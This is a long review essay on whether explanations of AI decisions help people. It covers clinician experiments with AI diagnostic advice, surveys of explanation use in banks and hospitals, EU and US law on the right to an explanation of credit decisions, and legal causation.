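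The radiologists' responses to GPT-4 can be divided in the same way. The ranges below cover cases with both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4.

| Format | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct GPT-4's errors. It did help compared with a list of five possible diagnoses, where radiologists often accepted the top suggestion when it was wrong. Compared with the diagnosis alone, reasoning led them to accept right advice more often and wrong advice about as often. GPT-4 misdiagnosed only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, and these were not always the same cases.

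An experiment with used cars separates persuasion from information more clearly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. Some people in each group also received explanations in ordinary language. The researchers chose cars for which the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct.

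When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. The written explanations made decisions more accurate, but they also made participants more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. Accepting more advice at random can raise accuracy if the advice is usually right. If advice on yes-or-no decisions is right three times in four, a person who accepts ten more pieces of it at random will on average gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 2.5.

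Experiments on how doctors handle wrong advice have mostly been discouraging. Ud Din and colleagues describe one by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty explanation method can't explain the result. In another experiment, with 28 clinicians and breast cancer cases, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In a third, eye-tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

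The dermatologists in the second melanoma study looked at more points when they disagreed with the system. With explanations, their eyes settled on an average of 22.7 points per image when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. With the diagnosis alone, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2, so the increase was similar with or without explanations. Chanda and colleagues point out that eye-tracking can't show why someone looked at a particular spot.

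Some researchers have therefore tried to make advice harder to accept without thinking. One approach gives the doctor evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single recommendation, and another shows similar past cases. Both improved accuracy in experiments that Ud Din and colleagues describe, and the researchers also reported better-calibrated trust with the first and no complacency with the second. Only ten doctors took part in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so these results justify little more than a larger trial. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work on "cognitive forcing", which makes advice harder to accept and reduces overreliance but requires more effort from people.

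### Learning when the advice is wrong

People may need to find out when advice was wrong before they can learn to spot errors, but most experiments don't give them this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues collected for an earlier meta-analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice round. Only ten of the 74 gave participants the correct answer after each case.

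The reanalysis uses a stricter benchmark than Haag's. It compares a person working with an AI system against whichever of the two did better alone, so a positive result means that the combination beat both. The original meta-analysis had found that combinations did worse than this benchmark on average. Berger and colleagues then separated the studies by whether participants got explanations and feedback:

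| Condition | Results pooled | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference between the two conditions is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Plausibly, an explanation gives people something to learn from. If a dermatologist learns from feedback that the system was wrong each time it cited a certain pattern, she can distrust that reason next time. Without feedback, the same explanation would only make the advice sound better supported.

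Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is, but their data don't establish this. The interval for the effect of explanations with feedback includes zero, and no study in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The few studies that provided feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, although the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded. An experiment that varied explanations and feedback separately could test the idea directly.

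The idea has an awkward consequence for lending, because bank staff don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A doctor may get a biopsy result within days, but only for lesions that someone decided to remove.

### From vignettes to practice

Vignettes let researchers give many clinicians the same case and check every answer, which is hard to do with real patients, but they leave out much of clinical work. A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and may catch an error that a participant in Jabbour's trial could not. The same doctor may also have less time and more interruptions than someone filling in a survey. The first difference could reduce the effect of biased advice and the second could increase it, so researchers cannot tell from the trial whether such advice would lower accuracy on a ward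 by more or less than 11 points.

Researchers also decide how often the advice is wrong. In Jabbour's trial, biased models gave the advice in half of the vignettes that included AI advice. With heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when the model was sound and fell by 9.1 when it was biased. On those estimates, the gains and losses would cancel out if about a third of cases had biased advice. A hospital with a lower share would benefit overall, but hospitals rarely know their share, and explanations did little to help clinicians discover it.

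The mix of cases is artificial too. Half the images in the second melanoma study showed melanomas, and every image showed a lesion that someone had already thought suspicious enough to biopsy, whereas most moles dermatologists see are clearly benign. The doctors also had no information about the patients. Short experiments can't show what happens after months of use, when doctors may have learned a system's weaknesses or stopped looking at its explanations.

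The main difference between these experiments and a review by a court or regulator is that the researchers know the correct answers. They can count a clinician's mistakes because they know which patients had pneumonia. Someone reviewing a loan refusal has no known correct answer to check against, and must also decide whether the lender followed the law. The participants were also making new judgements, whereas a court examines a decision that someone else has already made and may want to defend.

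## What surveys and reviews show about use in practice

In an experiment, researchers show the explanation to everyone who is supposed to see it, but in a bank or a hospital, somebody has to decide whether to produce explanations at all, who receives them, and how much time those people have to read them. Surveys and interviews show how organisations make these choices, though they seldom measure whether decisions improved as a result.

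### Mostly engineers

Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed two groups. In about twenty interviews in technology and finance, they asked data scientists who did not yet use explanations what they hoped to get from them. They asked organisations that did use explanations which kinds they had deployed and for whom. They found that engineers used explanations mainly to debug and develop models. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), which interviewed engineers and product owners at news organisations in several countries, cites this finding and evidence that engineers with different backgrounds and tasks need different explanations.

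Even practitioners who use explanations regularly may not know how good the explanations are. In interviews about language-processing software for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), they said that judging the quality of explanations was one of their main difficulties.

*Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (2025), which compares software providers with dairy farmers, found little research on how end users receive the explanations that developers build into real systems. A case in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) suggests why an explanation may not be enough for end users. When an AI system flags an unusual reading from a pump, service technicians help determine whether it indicates a serious fault or something rare but normal. The answer depends on the pump as well as the model,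 and technicians can only investigate if their employer gives them time. A long-running study at a clinic, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), similarly found that a system's trustworthiness did not depend solely on explaining its inner workings.

### Banks and their supervisors

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, covers 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those used some explanation method. The most common methods were general rankings of feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). More than half of firms used at least three methods.

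Yet among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses. A firm can run SHAP on a purchased model and get a score for every feature without learning how the supplier chose the training data. The 81% is also a share of firms, so a bank that applies SHAP only to its fraud model counts the same as one that explains every loan refusal. Adoption has since grown. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports on the fourth survey in the series, published on 26 October 2026.

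Interviews give a better idea of who reads the explanations. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of three large Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities about consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. In all three areas, the banks intended their AI systems and explanations for people inside the bank.

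The clearest use of post-hoc explanation was in detecting money laundering. One bank gave its investigators SHAP output with each suspicious transaction to show which features had led the model to flag it. Analysts at another bank received the most relevant features and checked them against other sources.

In lending, by contrast, one bank showed employees a traffic-light colour for each mortgage application, based on a logistic regression with about ten variables. It withheld a detailed account of the model from them in case they gamed it. Another bank considered its model developers the most important audience for explanations of its consumer-credit model. Its staff thought that explaining the model to customers was technically possible, but that they would first have to find out what kinds of explanation different customers could understand.

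Applicants who were refused a loan did get reasons, usually from a human adviser rather than an explanation method. Kuiper and colleagues report that most refusals followed from Dutch lending standards, which limit how much a person may borrow. An explanation of the model would matter more when the rules allowed a loan but the model advised against it. The banks did not consider this a problem because their models were simple enough at the time.

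The supervisors wanted more information than some of the banks expected. The researchers listed ten kinds, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the people accountable for the system, and the supervisors considered all ten relevant in every area. When asked what supervisors would need, the banks gave five sets of answers. Two sets included all or nearly all of the ten kinds, two included six, and one included only four. Three of the five sets left out the reasons for a particular outcome.

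Kuiper and colleagues suggest that banks tended to focus on explaining the model, while supervisors wanted an account of the whole system around it, including who was responsible for data quality. SHAP can't provide that wider account. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may also partly reflect bank employees' limited knowledge of the regulations. They interviewed 21 people from one country when most of the models were simple, so the study can't show how common these arrangements are now.

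### The wrong explanation for the reader

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that different readers' needs can conflict. The 17 researchers, some of whom have developed explanation methods, still consider explanations vital. They object to treating an explanation as good in itself, because its value depends on who receives it and for what purpose.

In one example, a lender gives a refused applicant a SHAP list of 100 important features. An engineer might use the list to look for faults, but the applicant needs to know that another $200 of income would have got her the loan. In another example, a credit officer doesn't understand the scores given for 20 features. The officer is convinced that only income matters and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

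In their more serious example, a judge rejects a plea agreement because an explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features in a prediction of reoffending, even though the model had predicted a low risk. A developer checking which inputs the model relies on could use such a list, but the judge treats it as a list of reasons to be severe. A ranking by importance doesn't have to show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

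An accurate, clear explanation can also reach someone who will misuse it. Suppose a credit card company tells customers that it flagged a payment because it was for exactly $500, or because a transfer in China came within ten hours of a purchase in a US shop. Fraudsters could use the same explanation that helps honest customers understand why their payment failed to learn to avoid round amounts and space out their transactions. The Dutch investigators needed this kind of detail, but a bank would have good reason not to publish it.

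Some explanations are of no use to anyone. If the company also explained why each of 100 million daily transactions was *not* suspicious, and each explanation cost one cent, it would spend $1 million a day on messages that customers don't want.

These examples are invented, so they show how harm could arise but not how often it does. Martens and colleagues call for research into how frequent and severe each problem is, and for fieldwork on what people in organisations need. They argue that much of the field currently follows researchers' interests. Górski similarly argues, also without counting cases, that technical explanations in consumer credit often give borrowers nothing they can act on.

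### What explanation systems let people do

A user who gets an unsuitable explanation could still learn something by asking the system another question. Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, examined how many systems allow this. They started with 165 articles from a search covering 2019 to 2021 and kept 33 that showed machine-generated explanations. They sorted the 34 systems in these articles into seven levels by how much each helps a person work out how the AI behaves, giving each system the highest level that any part of its explanation reached.

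| Level | What the user receives | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | what the AI looked at, such as a heatmap | 9 |
| 2. Successes | cases it got right | 3 |
| 3. Failures | cases it got wrong | 2 |
| 4. Reasoning | the rules by which it decides | 6 |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | why it got cases wrong | 0 |
| 6. Exploration | how changes to the input would affect the output | 12 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | a way to correct the system, which adapts in return | 2 |

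The counts come from the scores for individual systems, which place 14 systems at the top two levels, although the article's conclusion gives the number as 11. Afroogh and colleagues cite the analysis as evidence that most explanation systems are shallow. Of the 34 systems, 20 did reach only level 4 or below, but Hoffman and colleagues called the share at level 6 relatively high and saw signs of progress.

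However, the label "exploration" can overstate what users are able to do. One level 6 system gives loan applicants a counterfactual about their income but doesn't necessarily let them try other changes. Level 7 is also hard to distinguish from level 6. The article uses almost the same words to describe how two image-search systems let users mark wrong results, but one system scored 6 and the other 7. The first two raters agreed on only about half the systems. They and a third rater reached full agreement after discussing the cases and revising the definitions.

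A high level doesn't mean that an explanation is accurate or that anyone understood it. Hoffman and colleagues leave open whether higher levels help users understand the AI better. Most of the 34 systems were research projects, so the analysis shows what developers could offer rather than what organisations had put into use. Only 11 of the original 165 articles reported experiments with people, which the researchers call a major shortcoming of the field.

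### Medical imaging

Medicine has more studies of the intended users, but most are small. Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They included 51 studies and, at the final stage of selection, rejected 90 others because no healthcare professionals had evaluated the explanations.

The typical study involved ten clinicians. The reviewers counted 861 clinicians in all, but that total includes the 118 non-experts in the largest study. They rated only eight studies at low risk of bias and about 60% at high risk, and any study with fewer than ten clinicians was automatically rated high risk. The review is also incomplete. It can't include Jabbour's trial of biased advice, which had 457 participants, because its largest study had 118.

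The results look very different depending on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it directly | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful for their work | 22 | 20 |
| Clinicians understood it | 33 | 25 |
| Clinicians' trust or confidence rose | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnoses or decisions improved | 34 | 23 |
| Clinicians avoided following wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

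The studies in the first three rows rely heavily on clinicians' self-reports. In one of the stronger studies, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an AI system's output better than they did. The fourth row includes comparisons with clinicians working alone, so some of the improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanations. The last row is the closest to what a reviewer does, and it has the fewest studies. Of its six studies, two found that explanations had a negative effect, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. The two positive results came from designs intended to make clinicians think harder before accepting advice.

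Ud Din and colleagues classify only four studies as prospective deployments, meaning that clinicians used the system in their work with real or nearly real patients. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while they read chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another deployment, at three centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues don't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's predictions.

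A third deployment, in pregnancy ultrasound, involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The explanations identified anatomical landmarks and problems with image quality, and clinicians judged them useful in about three-quarters of cases. Such an explanation can prompt someone to retake a poor scan, regardless of what it reveals about the model. But a clinician can find an explanation useful even when the diagnosis it supports is wrong.

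### Missing studies

None of the 51 studies followed clinicians over a long period to see whether they learned when to distrust a system, stopped reading its explanations, or lost skill at diagnosing without it. Ud Din and colleagues also found almost no evidence about patients' health, and no randomised trials in clinical care. A hospital network could fill part of this gap by giving all its clinicians the same AI advice, adding explanations at randomly chosen hospitals, and comparing missed diagnoses and patients' outcomes over a year or more.

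For lending, neither the UK survey nor the Dutch interviews followed refused applicants to find out whether they understood the reasons they received, discovered mistakes in their files, or got a decision reversed. Nor did they test whether explanations help a supervisor find unlawful lending. A bank could begin by testing its own reviewers on copies of old applications in which it has planted mistakes, such as another person's debts. Because it would know where the mistakes were, it could count how many the reviewers catch with and without explanations.

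## What laws and courts require an explanation to contain

Lenders in Europe and the United States have to give refused applicants some kind of explanation, even though there is little evidence about whether these explanations help. The legislation describes the content only in general terms such as "meaningful information" and "specific reasons", and doesn't mention SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method, so courts and regulators have had to work out what an explanation must contain.

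### The right to know the "logic involved"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

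Articles 13, 14 and 15 add a duty to supply "meaningful information about the logic involved". The organisation must volunteer this information when it obtains someone's data (Articles 13 and 14) and supply it on request (Article 15). The regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in recital 71, part of its preamble. Górski recounts that scholars therefore disagreed about whether people had a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

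Another dispute was about who makes the decision when a credit agency calculates a score and a bank acts on it. In December 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the duty to explain by pointing out that the bank refused the loan.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

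The leading case on what the explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman identified as CK a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her, and lost in October 2019. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The court held that this did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score.

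That ruling became final, but CK still received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert said the agency should disclose the personal data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also supply the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

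The Vienna court had good reason to want a check. The agency had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the profile that led to the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what the information must contain to be "meaningful", and whether that information must be enough for CK to challenge the decision effectively. It also asked whether she must be able to verify that the decision was based on what the agency had told her, and what should happen if the agency's answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data.

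### What the Court of Justice decided

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Even if the calculation is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.

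The expert's formula would not satisfy this by itself, although the ruling doesn't forbid companies to disclose a formula. The judges ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. They reasoned that the right exists to let people express their view and contest the decision, and that people can't do either effectively if they don't understand the reasons for it.

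For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. This is very close to a counterfactual explanation, but the wording is permissive, so it does not require counterfactuals or make them sufficient in every case.

CK got less of what she wanted on checking the explanation. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check that they are correct, and the agency must explain why its "actual" profile differed from the result it had sent her. But the judges did not require the agency to give her the list of other people's scores, or any other way to test the explanation herself. Because the agency must explain the procedure it "actually" used, a false account would breach its duty, but this requirement doesn't help her detect one.

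The rules on trade secrets partly fill this gap. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The judges held that EU law precludes such a rule because the interests must be weighed case by case. A judge may therefore see the formula even if CK never does, and could ask an expert to recalculate her score.

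The judgment is also hard to reconcile with some earlier national rulings. Górski describes decisions in Amsterdam and Austria under which companies had to disclose only the weights their systems give to each factor across all cases. A right to an explanation of the result requires information about the individual case. If Ana learns that debts make up half of a typical applicant's score, she still doesn't know what decided her own refusal.

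### Consumer credit and the AI Act

For consumer loans, a more specific law now supplements the GDPR. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The consumer can request "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also express her view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision, because the assessment only has to involve automated processing.

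Article 86 of the AI Act covers credit and other decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in making the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

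This right, set out in Article 86, appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the provisions not postponed apply from the August date. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for the article.

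People already have the right to an explanation in law under Article 86, but they may not yet be able to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which won't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. An organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. It could also rely on the amended rule for existing systems, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If a high-risk system was in service before the relevant part of Chapter III takes effect, the Act generally applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this rule would indefinitely exempt from Article 86 a scoring model that was installed in 2026 and never redesigned. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed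 deadline of 2 August 2030. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed other provisions but not Article 86. The amended Act doesn't settle the question, so a court may have to.

Whenever it takes effect, Article 86 will apply only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring at all, because the Consumer Credit Directive does. That is probably correct for most consumer loans, but a person who borrows for a business is not a consumer, and the phrase "to the extent" means Article 86 could still apply to anything the directive omits. An AlgoSoc contribution argues that the right may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The right's main use may be in areas such as employment and education, when a person makes the decision with a system's help and the GDPR's rule on solely automated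 decisions may not apply.

### The American duty to give reasons

American law requires lenders to explain less about the system and more about why they refused a particular applicant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

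The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to describe factors it actually considered or scored, and to include every principal one. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even if it doesn't tell her whether she had moved too recently.

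For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another uses the average of all applicants. Suppose Ana's income earns her 30 points and her debts 10:

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for debts | Ana's shortfall on income | Ana's shortfall on debts |
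|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who just passed | 34 | 25 | 4 | 15 |
| All applicants | 48 | 22 | 18 | 12 |

Her biggest problem is debt in the first row and income in the second. The lender could list both factors here, but in a system with dozens of factors, the choice of comparison group can determine which ones appear in the notice. Regulation B leaves that choice to the lender. Shapley values depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

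### What scores and counterfactuals supply

No method discussed so far satisfies all these duties by itself.

| Duty | A list of attribution scores | A counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: the procedure and principles actually applied | Names the data that contributed, but not what a change in them would do | Gives the effect of one change, but may omit other data that the model used |
| Consumer Credit Directive: the assessment, including its logic, risks, significance and effects | Covers part of the logic, but not the risks or how much the assessment affected the decision | Covers an effect on the model's output, but not the risks |
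| AI Act: the system's role and the decision's main elements | Omits the system's role and anything that a person considered | Has the same omissions |
| US law: the specific principal reasons | Can identify candidates, if someone turns the negative scores into words | May omit a principal reason |

Ana's Shapley values fit the European duties poorly, since she can't learn from them that low debts would have got her the loan. Her lender could instead write: "We used your income and your debts. We approve only applicants with a steady income and low debts. Your debts were high. If they had been low, we would have approved you." Ana would then know which data the lender used, what procedure it applied, and how different data would have changed the result. This explanation would probably satisfy the test in CK's case, although the directive would also require the lender to mention the risks.

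A lender that uses a four-row table can easily write the required explanation. A lender that uses a large network can still list the data and report how the result changes when the applicant's debts are lower, but it may have trouble stating the principles that the network applied. If it describes a simpler model that imitates the network, it may describe a procedure it didn't apply. The law gives lenders a reason to prefer a model they can describe accurately, though it doesn't ban black boxes.

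Counterfactuals fit the American duty less well than they fit the judges' suggestion in CK's case. For the lender that adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings, a counterfactual about salary would be true, but it could leave out savings, which may also have been a principal reason for the refusal. Attribution scores at least cover every feature, so they suit a notice that lists reasons, provided the lender removes the features that helped the applicant.

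Regulators can demand much more information from a lender than applicants can, so they don't have to rely on a list of scores alone. The GDPR gives supervisory authorities access to all the information they need for their tasks, and Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code.

### The argument for justification

If Ana's lender sends her the four sentences above, she will know what happened, but not whether the lender was entitled to refuse her on that basis. Górski argues that the right to explanation should cover this too, because a right limited to technical detail becomes a "regulatory fiction", in which the company complies formally but the consumer gains nothing she can use.

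The argument draws on a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and the reasoning that connects them, but doesn't have to record the brain activity or stray thoughts that led to the decision. On this view, explanation methods show consumers how a model reached its decision rather than the reasons that justify it.

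Górski also compares a credit score to an expert witness's opinion. A Polish court may rely on an expert, but it can't justify its judgment merely by noting that the expert has decided the matter. A bank that relies on a score to refuse credit should likewise have to defend the refusal in its own words, citing the relevant facts, legal rules and contract terms, in a form that both the applicant and a supervisory body can examine.

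This reading has some legal support. The directive requires an explanation of the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic. It also limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances that is necessary and proportionate to the loan, so a lender that used her social contacts would have to show how they met that standard. Guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board call for an account of why the categories of data are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision, which neither SHAP nor a counterfactual can supply. Górski adds that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification when a decision involves automated processing.

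The evidence that technical explanations fail consumers is weaker than the argument about their purpose. Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of output from LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally use. These studies tested particular displays on professionals, so they don't show that a plain sentence about debts would confuse a borrower. Since CK's case, a lender can't meet its duty merely by sending the borrower a complex formula. The national rulings Górski discusses also date from 2023 and 2024, before the Court of Justice said that an explanation must cover the individual result.

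### Why a challenge needs the facts of the processing

The judgment in CK's case supports the view that an explanation should tell people what a company did with their data, because they need to know this before they can contest a decision. The CJEU links the right of access to several others, including the rights to correct data, have them erased, object to their use and claim compensation. A person who doesn't know which data the company used can't tell which of these rights to exercise.

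If the lender has entered someone else's debts under Ana's name, it might justify the refusal by writing, "Your debts exceed the limit in our lending policy, which complies with the law." The reasoning would be sound, but the refusal would still be wrong. A list of the data used, including "debts: €40,000", would let her spot the mistake at once. Similarly, in CK's case, a conflict between two factual accounts of her profile exposed the problem, which a well-argued defence of the refusal might have hidden.

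A justification can also be sound without being the lender's real reason. A bank that refused Ana because of her surname could truthfully write that her debts were too high under its policy. Górski's account of discovery and justification allows for this, since judges too have biases and intuitions that their written reasons omit. In the American case of Eric Loomis, as Górski describes it, the courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk score because the decision had a separate rationale. Relying on justification alone is therefore risky, because respectable reasons can make it seem unnecessary to examine the score. The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" guards against this, at least if a court or regulator checks the answer.

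Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. This could make good reasons easier to read, but it could also produce a plausible defence of every refusal with almost no effort, including those that nobody at the bank had reconsidered.

Both sides are right about different stages of a dispute. Before Ana can object, she needs to know which data and procedure the lender used and how different data would have changed the result. Once she objects, the lender should have to show that the data were accurate and that the law and its own policy allowed the refusal. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive follow roughly this order, because they pair the right to an explanation with a right to contest the decision or have the lender review it. Górski would require the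 lender to justify the refusal at the outset. This would help applicants who don't know which rules protect them, provided that the lender also has to disclose the facts they would need to prove its justification wrong.

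## Whether an explanation can prove the cause of a decision in law

An applicant who sues a lender usually has the burden of proof. Suppose Ana's lender recorded another person's debts under her name, and she sues for compensation after being refused a loan. She must show that the false entry caused the refusal. An explanation of the lender's model seems the obvious evidence, but how much it helps depends on what courts mean by a cause.

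### The but-for test and its gap

Courts usually start with the but-for test, considering whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful act. If a hospital carelessly sends home a poisoned man whom no treatment could have saved, its carelessness does not cause his death.

The but-for test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The house would have burned down without either one of the fires, so under the test neither person caused the damage. Because of such cases, the High Court of Australia held in 1991 that the but-for test was useful but not the only test of causation. Legal scholars have proposed a wider test, under which a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together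 enough to produce the harm. Each fire meets this test because, together with the dry timber, it was enough to destroy the house without the other fire.

Ana's high debts are a but-for cause of the model's refusal, because the model would approve her if her debts were low and her income stayed steady. Ben's case is like that of the burned house. The model would still refuse him if he had low debts or a steady income but not both, so neither his high debts nor his unsteady income is a but-for cause, although both are causes under the wider test. His Shapley values of −0.125 for each factor might suggest that each made a small difference, but changing either one alone would not change the decision.

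A court couldn't solve this by learning to read the scores better. Suppose a second lender approves anyone who has either a steady income or low debts. If both lenders compare Ben with an applicant who has both, his scores are identical:

| Lender's rule | Ben's income score | Ben's debts score | Result if only his income were steady | Result if only his debts were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must be good | −0.5 | −0.5 | refuse | refuse |
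| Either is enough | −0.5 | −0.5 | approve | approve |

At the first lender neither factor is a but-for cause, and at the second both are.

A different kind of score, one that measures a factor's responsibility for a decision, would come closer to what a court needs. One proposed measure is 1 divided by (1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive and gets a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote gets 1/6. By this measure, Ana's debts score 1 and each of Ben's factors scores 1/2.

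Even then, a court has to decide which facts to change. Suppose both entries in Ben's file are false, because a credit agency reported someone else's debts and his employer wrongly reported that his job had ended. Correcting either entry alone leaves the refusal in place, so the agency and the employer can each blame the other. If the lender made both mistakes, a court could correct them together, and the model would approve him. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the court has to decide on legal grounds which errors to correct together.

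To test whether a false entry affected a decision, the court must also choose what value to put in its place. Suppose a lender records debts of €40,000 when the true figure is €25,000, and its model refuses anyone above €20,000. A counterfactual explanation that debts of €20,000 would have led to approval could be true. But the model would also have refused the applicant with the correct figure, so the mistake did not change the decision.

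### When the other side supplies the explanation

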